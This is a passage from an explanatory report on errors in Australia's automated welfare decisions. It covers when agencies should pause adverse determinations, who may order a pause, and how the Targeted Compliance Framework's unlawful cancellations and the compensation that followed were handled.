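The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide, whose checklist is voluntary, advises agencies to plan for large-scale errors before they switch a system on. The plan should cover options such as suspending decisions, remaking them individually, or waiving debts in bulk. Staff should also be able to turn off the affected part of the system, and a trained officer should be able to decide cases by hand.

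An agency still has to decide how many errors justify a pause. Let *e* be the share of adverse determinations that are wrong, and let a wrongly withheld dollar do *k* times as much harm as a dollar paid to someone who is not entitled to it. For each dollar at stake, a pause prevents harm worth *e* × *k* and costs 1 − *e*. Pausing is therefore worthwhile when

*e* > 1 / (1 + *k*)

Suppose an agency stops 1,000 payments of $300 each week, and 10 percent of those decisions are wrong. Pausing the decisions for a week keeps 100 people from losing a total of $30,000, but pays $270,000 to people who are not entitled to it. The pause makes sense if *k* is more than nine, which is plausible for a family about to lose its home but less so for a disputed $240 physiotherapy bill. If staff can decide the cases by hand in the meantime, pausing takes only their time, so it is justified at a much lower error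 rate.

This calculation does not apply to a method that is probably unlawful. An agency should stop using such a method promptly, even if most of the results would have been the same. Australia's employment department waited ten months. An agency can also set other triggers for stopping in advance: an error rate above the agreed limit in a blind review, a jump in denials that follows an update and that nobody can explain within a few days, or the loss of the audit trail. In most cases the agency needs to stop only the adverse decisions and can let the software keep approving claims.

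Somebody must have the authority to do this. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), which guides officials who commission Australian legislation, says that a law allowing automated decisions must identify, by position, the person ultimately responsible for them, usually the minister or the agency head. This settles who answers for a wrong decision, but an agency head may be the last to hear of a fault and has reason to hope it is minor. It would be safer to let a less senior official, such as the head of quality assurance, pause adverse determinations at once, and to require the agency head's approval and independent test results before they restart.

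Australia has followed the second half of this arrangement. Simon Duggan, head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, promised in August 2026 to restart the paused powers only when "satisfied that decision-making processes and IT systems will operate as intended". His *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* made the restart depend on successful testing, better guidance for staff and additional safeguards. Two powers resumed on 26 October: suspending payments to people who refuse work, and cancelling payments to people who do not get back in touch within four weeks. The department expects the rest to follow in early 2027. It was still considering comments on its draft Digital Protections Framework, the safeguards that a 2022 law required. The welfare organisation ACOSS wants the whole scheme abolished. Its *Remove payment suspensions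 now after damning Deloitte report* (2025) cites Deloitte's finding that the system applied penalties "without sufficient safeguards".

When a department pauses cancellations, the letters warning people about them also have to change. The department stopped one kind of cancellation in July 2024 but did not announce this until February 2025. That same month, Services Australia was still warning a jobseeker that one more failure could end their payments.

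### Finding and repaying the people harmed

The search for affected cases should involve rerunning every case decided while the wrong rule was in use, not just those that drew complaints. The Ombudsman's guide recommends keeping old versions of a system's rules working where an agency may need to make backdated decisions.

After the Australian cancellations, the department could easily identify all 964 people affected from its records, but repaying them was harder. It wrote to them in June 2025, eleven months after the pause, and offered compensation only to those it thought would have kept their payments if an official had considered the matter properly. By 1 December it had recommended $936,125 for 651 people, about $1,440 each. The others could send more information, and 54 did.

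The department argued that its compensation scheme requires it to assess each person's actual loss. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called this unfair because people had to find evidence of what had happened to them up to three years earlier, after a mistake that was entirely the government's. The first letters did not include the dates when people's payments had been cancelled. Paying the remaining 313 people the same average amount would have cost about $450,000. Some would have received money that a lawful decision would have denied them, but the department would have saved the expense of arguing over compensation.

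An IT fault meant that, between December 2020 and December 2025, cancellations of payments to people who had not got back in touch within four weeks generally took effect too early, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*. The Guardian has put the number of unlawful cancellations at more than 300,000. The department is using its own data to find the people most likely to have lost out, and since October 2026 has been inviting them in batches to claim compensation. It will check whether a person had found a job, earned too much to qualify or moved to another payment at the time, according to its *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*.

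Those checks are reasonable, since someone who had started a well-paid job may have lost nothing. But an invitation to claim, like an appeal, helps only the people who respond. Where an agency's records already show what it owes, it should pay that sum without waiting for a claim, and then invite people to ask for more if they had to borrow money or fell behind on rent.

An insurer can do the same for patients who paid their own bills, and refund people in Helen Marsh's position their $240 without waiting to hear from them. A clinician should phone patients who went without treatment, starting with the most recent denials, because some may still benefit from the care.
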